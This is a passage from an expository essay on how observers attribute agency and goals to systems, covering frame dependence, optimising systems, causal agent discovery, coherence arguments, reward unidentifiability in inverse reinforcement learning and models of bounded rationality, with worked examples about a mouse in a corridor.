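That conclusion also faces a regress. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the problem that if a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another to separate it from its own, and so on. Samengo admits that she has no finished account of the self, which is both the observer and the thing observed. The regress is a serious problem for the view that observers bring agents into existence. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that a description needs a boundary, because a person can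 draw a line around a thermostat without anyone first drawing one around them.

### Frame dependence

The boundary is only one of the choices an observer makes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that an observer can't establish any of these properties without a prior commitment, and it calls the full set of commitments a *reference frame*.

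The boundary between a system and its environment can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as an object in the world. Similarly, an observer of a learning program could include its random number generator and whole neural network in the agent, or only the last few layers of the network, and even the best policy can differ between these descriptions. Whether something is the source of its own action also depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. When a wrecking ball hits a wall and the wall falls, most people would trace the fall to the ball and its operator rather than to the wall.

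Attributing a goal also requires a commitment about which goals count, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits some goal, as Dennett's lectern did. It is equally unclear what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy appears to adapt because it responds differently to different inputs, but its response to any given input never changes.

The goals an observer attributes to a system also depend on how the observer describes the states of the world. *Goal-directedness* describes an imaginary chess program that treats its two knights as different pieces and takes account of which way they face. It may fail to recognise a winning position because the wrong knight is on the board. Its play looks poor as chess, but an observer who watched it for long enough might realise that it was playing expertly at a slightly different game, in which these details counted.

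*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) models an agent and its environment as two connected machines. Anyone could in principle test how the machines move, but the observer chooses the goal, which is a set of states the observer treats as good. A different observer might attribute a different goal, and different beliefs, to the same machine.

Agency can depend on an observer's frame and still be an objective feature of a system, although *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame dependence makes it a property of a perspective instead. Speed also depends on a frame. Someone who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and anybody can check both figures. Likewise, once an observer has settled what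 the system is and what counts as adapting, whether it adapts is a matter of fact.

Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they offer neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They suggest that observers might select frames by how well they predict or explain, and on that basis some frames are better than others.

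### Flint's optimising systems

Another response is to stop trying to pick out an agent. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) treats whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on as one physical system. An *optimising system* tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed on the way.

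One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), a small step down the slope of the function (x² − 2)². If the estimate starts at 1, it moves to 1.004 and then keeps rising to about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it gradually falls back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

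The basin excludes some of the numbers the computer can represent, although Flint takes it to include them all. From −1 the program moves toward the negative root, at 0 it stops, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,900 and then moves even further away. An observer who applies the definition has to find the edges of the basin by trial or calculation, even for a program of a few lines.

A team building a house from a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall, the builders replace it. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but this doesn't qualify because the water never moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one, and a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to go back in.

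Flint describes optimising systems by three features. *Robustness* is the range and size of disturbances the system can absorb. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot assigned to get the ball there may be able to move it past the barrier. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but a tree has no separate part that makes the rest grow, even though it grows towards its full size and can sprout again after someone cuts it down to the base. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own.

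This approach deals well with a puzzle raised by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A person can't earn money without a working liver, so is the liver optimising for the person's bank balance? Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which part does the optimising need not have an answer, any more than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The approach also fits the heated room, which returns to 20°C after someone opens a window, because we don't have to decide whether the switch or the heater is responsible.

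Flint's approach still needs an outer boundary. He seals his builders in a chamber with their food, materials and power supply, and he encloses his tree in a cube of air and soil 100 metres across. He also has to set a time limit or assume an outside source of power, because everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays. His definition is also broad enough to count a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system, whereas *Defining optimization* remarks that most people take an interest in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. The more serious drawback for goal attribution is that an observer often wants to know which part of a situation is pursuing the goal. If a person and an AI system together produce some result, knowing that the pair is an optimising system doesn't settle whose goal it was.

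### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for the part of a system that acts for a reason. They count as an agent anything that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

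They turn this idea into a test and illustrate it with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from choice to position and from position to cheese.

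Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for the cheese variable is how often the cheese lies on each side, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's own decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and keeps the change in place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about it. The question is whether the decision rule changes in response. The chances of getting the cheese show what a cheese-seeking mouse should do:

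| Chance of ending on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Gets the cheese by choosing right | Gets the cheese by choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The 0.70 in the first row is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, because the mouse can also slip onto the cheese by luck. Moving the cheese, or making the ice reverse most of the mouse's moves, makes left the better choice. A mouse that pursues cheese switches sides in both cases, so the test doesn't count a mouse that always turns right as an agent.

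The experimenter then cuts links to find out what the mouse wants. Suppose the mouse gets cheese on half the trials wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the cheese passes the corresponding check, because the cheese leads to nothing else in the model that the mouse could want. Finally, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese lies, it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. The test therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives correct labels under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in the model.

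Applying the test to the thermostat leads to a fourth boundary, which includes the process that created the system. If a cooler replaces the heater, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The finished policy is frozen and generally fails the test, while the training process passes. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goals, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the finished system and wants to predict its behaviour.

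The answer also depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. If the model omits the cheese, the test labels the mouse's position as its utility, as though the mouse liked being on the right. If the model omits the mouse's choice, the test labels the position as the decision. The level of detail also matters in actor-critic learning, where a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose one. A detailed model contains two agents, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims to follow them. A coarser model contains one agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, but they consider it a mistake when the procedure merges a human and a robot that share the same utility into one agent.

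MacDermott and colleagues, who took the test as their starting point, criticise it on other grounds. The test doesn't define what a mechanism is, so someone has to label the mechanism variables by hand. The mouse in the corridor and the mouse on ice have essentially the same causal structure, yet the procedure finds an agent only in the version with those labels. The result is also only yes or no. The procedure draws an arrow for any change in the decision rule, so a mouse whose chance of going right falls from 0.80 to 0.79 when the cheese moves gets the same result as one that switches sides completely. They regard the procedure as theoretical and hard to apply. Their own score, MEG, allows for degrees and needs no mechanism labels, though it too depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses.

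## Choosing candidate goals that not every behaviour satisfies

Once the boundary is drawn, the observer can look for a goal that explains the system's actions. As Dennett's lectern example showed, an observer can easily make some goal fit, and if every utility function is allowed, at least one will always fit the behaviour.

A mouse lives in a corridor of four cells with a wall at each end. At each step it moves left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. If it always does the same thing in the same cell, it has one of 2⁴ = 16 policies. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes all 16 equally good, and therefore optimal. That function is consistent with anything the mouse does, so attributing it to the mouse doesn't help predict how the mouse will move.

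A utility function that singles out what the mouse did is just as easy to find. Suppose the mouse starts in cell 2, goes to cell 3, comes back to cell 2, goes on to cell 1 and walks into the wall. If that exact path has a utility of 1 and every other path has 0, those four moves are the only optimal ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

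### Shah's argument and the replies

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) extends this from a single path to a whole policy. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system's policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. This can fail if runs can end. If the system's policy ends its run after two steps, it scores 2, while a policy that departs from it at the second step and keeps the run going for ten steps could score 9. A researcher who had published the same construction earlier pointed out that setting U to 0 after the first departure solves this.

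According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Some people concluded from this that a highly intelligent AI system would look like an expected utility maximiser and would therefore pursue goals. Shah objected to the last step, because every system maximises some utility function. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", neither of which seems to be pursuing a goal.

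One reader thought the twitching robot might be dangerous after all, since a robot that valued future twitching would try not to break down and might gather resources to protect itself. Shah replied that his robot was only a random number generator connected to motors. If it broke down, the utility function that fitted its behaviour would assign 1 to breaking down at that moment. The robot's behaviour could disprove the goal "twitch as much as possible", which implies that the robot will protect itself, but not the goal "do exactly what this robot does", because the observer fills in the details afterwards.

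*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that an agent is coherent if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not just if an outsider can find a utility function to fit it. This seems right, but it is of little use to an observer trying to infer those preferences from behaviour alone.

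Other critics said that coherence arguments were always meant to be about results. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three fewer pennies. No ranking of the fruits explains this, although a utility function over whole histories could rank that round of trading highest. Shah agreed that people had probably meant results, but pointed out that this was an extra premise that didn't follow from the mathematics. The way people train AI systems may well justify the premise, since training usually rewards results, but then the reason to expect goals comes from the training. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) goes further and denies that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies.

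### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An observer cannot predict behaviour from even a sensible goal without assuming something about how the system pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this assumption as a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

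Suppose a feeder in cell 4 drops a crumb whenever the mouse ends a step there. The mouse moves right in every cell and, once in cell 4, keeps pressing against the wall. If a crumb is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in cell 4 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Stepping left and coming back is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a perfect optimiser stays. But the mouse could also be a perfect contrarian, which always takes the action with the lowest value, if each crumb is worth −1 to it. Or it may follow the fixed rule "go right" and have no reward at all.

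| Cell | Optimiser, crumb worth 1 | Contrarian, crumb worth −1 | Fixed rule, crumb worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right 8.1, left 7.29 | right −8.1, left −7.29 | right 0, left 0 |
| 2 | right 9, left 7.29 | right −9, left −7.29 | right 0, left 0 |
| 3 | right 10, left 8.1 | right −10, left −8.1 | right 0, left 0 |
| 4 | right 10, left 9 | right −10, left −9 | right 0, left 0 |

The optimiser takes the higher number in each cell, the contrarian takes the lower one, and the mouse with a fixed rule ignores the numbers, so all three always go right. But someone who wants to help the mouse should refill the feeder for an optimiser and remove the feeder for a contrarian. Neither action makes any difference to a mouse that follows a fixed rule.

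Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show how large a helper's *regret* could be, meaning the difference between the best possible result and the result obtained. Whatever the helper does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out. This problem remains even when the observer knows the complete policy, so more observation doesn't necessarily solve it.

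Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few extra instructions to become a program for a pair. Suppose that the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long and that each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Then no pair can have a program shorter than 999,900 bits, and a program for each of these pairs needs no more than 1,000,100:

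- a planner that ignores reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with all those rewards negated.

All three are nearly as simple as possible, so we can't use a preference for simplicity to choose among them. Nor can we use it to distinguish a realistic account of someone's goals from its opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer.

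A small difference in length can still matter, because under AIXI's weights, 20 extra bits would make an explanation about a million times less likely. That might be enough to count against the contrarian, but the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

The proof is also limited because it shows that the three odd pairs are near the minimum length, but not that the true pair is longer. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a statement of what they want and how well they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, partly because human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to include the size of every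 such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so an account of someone's goals may partly reflect the culture of whoever wrote it. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for simple systems. Even if it is false, the true pair would only join the others near the minimum.

Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex wouldn't remove it either, because complexity can be moved from one to the other.

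### What one environment leaves open

Suppose the observer somehow knows that the mouse is a perfect optimiser. Many reward functions still predict the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between reward functions various kinds of data leave open, even with unlimited data. One kind of change that never affects the best policy is *potential shaping*. It starts from a function Φ that gives each state any number at all, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

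R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best path doesn't change.

In the corridor, let Φ be the value of the best action in each cell, which is 8.1, 9, 10 and 10 for cells 1 to 4. Moving right from cell 2 to cell 3 used to earn nothing, and now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Pressing against the wall in cell 4 used to earn a crumb, and now earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Every move to the right earns 0, while a move to the left earns −0.81, −1.71, −1.9 and −1 in cells 1 to 4. A mouse that wants crumbs and a mouse that dislikes going left therefore behave identically here.

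We couldn't tell these mice apart even if they made random mistakes. A *Boltzmann-rational* system chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, both mice go right 87% of the time in cell 3 and 69% of the time in cell 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, in a closely related model of choice, the policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it leaves those differences unchanged.

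An observer can learn more from a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes than from one that always acts optimally. If the mouse never goes left, moving left from cell 3 could reduce its return by 1.9 or by 190. If it sometimes goes left, the frequency shows how large the reduction is, provided that the observer knows β. This is why, as Skalse and colleagues find, a Boltzmann-rational policy is compatible with fewer reward functions than an optimal one.

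Another kind of change becomes possible when an action can have several results. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a mouse trying to go right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 and slides back to cell 2 with probability 0.1. If the mouse gets a crumb worth 1 for reaching cell 4, the immediate reward of this move is 0.9 on average. The average would be the same if reaching cell 4 were worth −100 and sliding back were worth 909, because 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 909 = 0.9. As long as the floor stays slippery, we can't tell from the mouse's choices which of these is true. If the floor dried out, a mouse with the first goal would go to the feeder and a mouse with the second would stay away. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can vary with the result of an action, changes of this kind can leave the reward almost completely undetermined wherever the environment's response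 to actions changes.

An observer who has only the mouse's path knows even less. A mouse that starts in cell 2 and always goes right never enters cell 1, so its path can't show whether it hates cell 1 or merely likes it less than the feeder. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for a broad class of environments, including continuous ones. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, and the starting conditions and dynamics are fixed, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward comes from potential shaping and changes to cases that never occur.

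Collecting more data from the same environment doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same policy produce data with the same distribution, so no method based on the data alone can separate them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on the records will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of those worlds.

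This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to compute the best policy for the same environment can use any of the reward functions that fit. But an observer who already knows the policy can predict behaviour in that environment without attributing a goal. A goal is most useful for predicting what the system will do in other environments, where the choice between reward functions can matter a lot.

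### Restrictions and their costs

An observer can restrict the candidates to goals about outcomes. This rules out a reward for moving right for its own sake, along with the mouse's dislike of going left. It doesn't rule out the constant utility function, which the observer must exclude separately. The restriction also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the description of the world includes a log of past actions, a goal about the log is effectively a goal about actions. Shah doubted that the restriction would work unless the description covered only the features that people care about.

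*Goal-directedness* lists several forms a goal can take, such as a set of target states, a reward for how things end, or a reward that adds up along the way. Goals that can depend on more of the path can explain more behaviour, but some real goals are about the path. If a mouse can hop or walk to the next cell and always hops, no goal about where it ends up explains why. Similarly, a goal about arriving at work can't distinguish a person who enjoys the walk from one who would rather take a taxi.

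A penalty on complex goals works best on long, irregular behaviour. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to fix whether a system moves left or right in each of 100 situations. A utility function that rewards exactly those moves generally needs about 100 bits, so it is no shorter than a plain list of the moves. But the penalty does little to rule out a goal for the agent that always chooses an action beginning with "A", because that agent's utility function is very short. The penalty also counts against attributing complicated goals to systems that really have them, as humans probably do. An observer can't reliably use it to distinguish a goal from its opposite, as the optimiser and the contrarian show.

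Another option is to fix a short list of goals before watching the system. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes this approach in goal recognition, a field that tries to work out what an agent is doing from its actions so far. The paper gives each goal on the list a prior probability, measures how efficiently the observed actions serve it, and converts the results into probabilities for the goals. Suppose the list for the corridor has four goals, one for each cell, and each goal is to be in that cell as soon and as often as possible. Only five of the 16 policies are optimal for any of them: always going left, always going right, and three in which the mouse ends up pacing between two neighbouring cells. A mouse that goes left from cells 1 and 3 and right from cells 2 and 4 fits none of the goals, so its behaviour would refute the claim that it optimally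 pursues one of them.

The list may leave out the true goal, however. If the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, the method will favour one of them even when they are all wrong. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a similar problem in research on how people weigh others' interests against their own. Most studies had tried only a few utility functions in a few games. A richer set of possibilities was worth its extra complexity, and distinctions that the simpler models had erased mattered. A longer list would be less likely to omit the true goal, but more policies would fit at least one goal on it.

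Economists and machine learning researchers often add a *normalisation*, a rule that selects one reward function from those that predict the same behaviour. In the corridor, the rule "moving right always earns 0" selects the mouse that dislikes going left, even if the real mouse wants crumbs. The rule gives a unique answer but no evidence that it is true. Observing the system in varied environments can sometimes make a unique answer unnecessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different dynamics guarantee a reward that transfers to new environments.

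None of these restrictions settles how rational the system is. For that, Armstrong and Mindermann think observers need *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

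Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a full house that only one hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as though he has that hand, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which reward she has, but only if we already assume a good deal about how people act on what they know.

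If a normative assumption is false, behaviour may never show it. An observer who is sure that poker players want money will take Alice's call as further evidence that she does, even if she is hoping to lose.

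## Modelling how a limited system would pursue the goal

The simplest assumption is that a system pursues a candidate goal as an idealised agent would. With a real system, this assumption can lead an observer to attribute nearly the opposite of the correct goal.

Suppose a chess program plays 100 games against a stronger opponent, wins 20, draws 10 and loses 70. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the program averages −0.5 on the goal of winning and +0.5 on the goal of losing. An observer who goes by results alone will conclude that it is trying to lose. Its moves are evidence against this, because a program trying to lose would give away its queen in the opening. But if the observer expects perfect play, the moves are also evidence against the goal of winning.

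A wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap is a harder case. An idealised agent trying to collect sugar would stay out, because a wasp that can't leave will never carry anything home. An idealised agent that wanted to end up in the trap would do what the wasp did. Looking at individual moves doesn't help, since each one took the wasp closer to the trap.

### Rogers's layers

The mathematician Morgan Rogers discusses both cases in *Goal-directedness*. His remedy is to explain behaviour by a goal together with the system's limits, which he arranges in layers:

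| Layer | What the observer specifies | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's model | The states of the world and what each action leads to | The same for every explanation |
| Ascribed model | How the system takes the world to work | The same as the observer's model |
| Goal | How much each outcome is worth | A constant value, if any |
| Knowledge | What the system knows about the present state | Unbiased use of the information it has |
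| Reasoning | How far and how well it works out consequences | No errors |

An explanation becomes more complex only where it departs from a default. All the explanations share the observer's model, so the model doesn't make one more complex than another, but using a different model can change the conclusion.

The ascribed model can leave out distinctions that the observer makes. Rogers imagines an animal that can't tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. A poisonous berry is worth −100 and a sweet one +2. If a share p of the plants is poisonous, a berry from a random plant is worth

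−100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 102p

on average. This is zero when p = 2/102, or about one plant in 51. If more of the plants are poisonous than that, the animal does best to avoid all the berries, even where the sweet ones are the most nutritious food around. If it can also eat a root worth 0.5, it should prefer the root once p exceeds 1.5/102, or about one plant in 68. An observer who can see the difference between the berries might think that the animal dislikes sweet ones, when it only lacks a distinction.

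A system's model of what its actions do can also be wrong. For example, a chess program's model of the game might leave out castling, a special move of the king and a rook.

Limited knowledge is a separate limit, because a player can understand a game perfectly and still not know its current state. In liar's dice, players roll their dice in secret and then make claims about all the dice on the table. Suppose two players have five dice each. The first has two sixes, and the second claims that there are at least four sixes on the table. The claim is true only if the second player has at least two sixes, which happens by chance about 20% of the time, so a challenge looks sensible. If the claim is true, an observer who could see every die might think that the challenger wanted to lose.

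Rogers represents knowledge as a probability for each state the system might be in. In liar's dice, the default probabilities follow from the dice. Where they can't be calculated so exactly, he uses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what the system can observe. A bias is a departure from the default. Someone who thinks sixes are less likely because several came up in the last round will put the chance below 20%, and the explanation has to describe that error separately. A player who takes the other player's claim as honest will put it higher, which may or may not be a mistake.

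To illustrate limits on reasoning, Rogers compares two chess programs, Deep Blue and the much weaker Shallow Green, which differ in how many positions they can examine and how they judge them. An ideal player would judge a position by its chances of winning across all the ways the game might go, whereas a simple program might only count pieces. If each position allows about 30 moves, a program that can examine 1,000 positions can look ahead to its own move and the reply (30² = 900), but not the move after that (30³ = 27,000). It will take an undefended pawn even if doing so lets the opponent force checkmate a few moves later.

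Given this limit, an observer would expect a program that is trying to win to make that blunder, and one that is trying to lose to leave its pieces where the opponent can take them. The observer can therefore tell a weak player from one that is trying to lose.

Changing only the model ascribed to the wasp is enough to explain why it enters the trap. Suppose that its goal is to bring food to the nest, the trap holds 10 units of syrup and a nearby flower holds 2. In the observer's model, a wasp escapes from the trap one time in a hundred, so the trap is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units and the flower is the better choice. If the wasp acts as though it could escape nine times in ten, the trap is worth 9 units and the wasp should go in. The same is true for any assumed chance of escape above 0.2.

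The error has to be larger if the wasp's future matters. If a free wasp would bring home another 30 units during its life, the flower is worth 32 units and the trap is worth 40 units multiplied by the chance of escape. The wasp should then enter only if it believes that chance is above 0.8. This account still requires just one false belief. Unlike the claim that the wasp wants to end up in the trap, it predicts that the wasp will ignore a trap with no syrup and fly home from one with an easy exit.

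### When a heuristic displaces the goal

A detailed model of a system's reasoning limits can completely replace the goal that was supposed to explain the system's behaviour. For example, an observer who knows that Shallow Green looks two moves ahead and picks the position in which it is furthest ahead on pieces can predict its moves without mentioning winning. Rogers points out that nothing in the formal set-up ties such a heuristic to the goal.

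Armstrong and Mindermann's optimiser and contrarian depend entirely on the reward, while a fixed rule ignores it. Rogers finds it hard to say how much the explanations between those extremes depend on a goal, and he expects the answer to be a matter of degree. He concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness from a single explanation in isolation.

An observer can at least check whether the goal affects the explanation's predictions, by changing the goal and keeping the other layers the same. If the wasp's goal were water instead of syrup, the explanation would predict that it goes to a puddle. If Shallow Green's goal were losing but the explanation still had it count pieces in the same way, the predictions would not change, and the explanation would fail the check. To pass, it would have to derive the counting from the goal, for example on the grounds that having more pieces usually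 leads to a win. Rogers likewise wants the search method to be sensitive to the goal rather than a separate part. However, the check doesn't exclude the contrarian, whose behaviour changes whenever the goal does.

Rogers also conjectures that any one of the layers after the observer's model can fit any behaviour as closely as one likes if it becomes complex enough, even with the others at their simplest. Suppose that cheese lies in plain view at the right-hand end of a corridor and a mouse walks left:

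| Layer that does the work | Explanation of the mouse | Support for the general claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed model | It thinks that moving left leads to the right-hand end | Open, following a suggestion by Shimi |
| Goal | It wants to be at the left-hand end | Shah's construction proves it |
| Knowledge | It thinks that the cheese is probably on the left | Open |
| Reasoning | It wants the cheese and picks the worse move | Armstrong's argument more or less shows it |

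The claim about knowledge seems to be false if read literally. In a model of the corridor where the cheese is always on the right, moving right is the better action from every square, so it stays better however unsure the mouse is about which square it is in. Not knowing its position therefore can't explain why this mouse goes left. Letting "knowledge" include what the actions do would rescue the claim, but the claim would then overlap with the one about the ascribed model. Rogers admitted that the open parts were not yet precise enough to prove, and remarked that a disproof would be more interesting.

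The two supported parts alone make a perfect fit unimpressive. Rogers expects the added complexity to be very similar whichever layer it is in. The wasp's overconfidence is a better explanation because this single error explains every trap the wasp enters.

### Error models in use

Researchers who infer goals from data usually replace all these layers with a single rule for how often the system makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that a system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the system makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Researchers can also assume that the system looks only a few moves ahead.

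These assumptions lead to different predictions for the mouse in the corridor of four cells with the feeder in cell 4. The table gives the chance that it moves right:

| Cell | Random slips, ε = 0.2 | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Looks one move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |

The goal is the same in all three columns. A mouse that wanders in cells 1 and 2 but never leaves the feeder fits the last column well. An observer who assumed that the mouse slips at random might conclude that it cares only weakly about crumbs.

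Orseau and colleagues don't know ε, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. When there are two actions and one of them is best, a record of T moves of which k are best then has the probability

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. If a mouse makes ten moves and all of them are towards the cheese, the goal of getting cheese gives this record a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a mouse that moves at random. With eight moves out of ten, the probability is 1/495, which is only about twice as good as chance.

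The formula also gives 1/11 when none of the ten moves is right. Averaging up to ε = 1 includes a system that always makes the wrong move, so with two actions a goal scores exactly as well as its opposite. The problem is smaller in the grid that Orseau and colleagues used, where the system can move in four directions. Each wrong move there could be any of three, which divides the probability of a particular sequence of ten wrong moves by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Capping ε at one half would remove the symmetry, but the observer would then be assuming that the system is right more often than wrong.

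Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, criticise the Boltzmann model because it doesn't account for how hard a good action is to find. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when it can easily find both. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A model in which choices depend only on the value of each action can't explain this change.

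One method estimates the system's goal and the amount of computation it uses together. The method suits procedures that give a usable answer whenever they are stopped, such as a search that goes one step deeper at each stage. Running the search once to its greatest depth also gives the predictions for all the smaller depths, so trying every computation budget takes no more computation than trying the largest.

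To test this, Jacob and colleagues built five artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed depth of 20. It also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked. It was less accurate about the agents' goals, even though the agents had been built to fit the method. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of how much each exit was worth.

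The method did at least as well as the Boltzmann model on human data from chess and a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out. The budgets it inferred rose with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. In chess, though, the method assumed that people were trying to win.

### How wrong an error model can be

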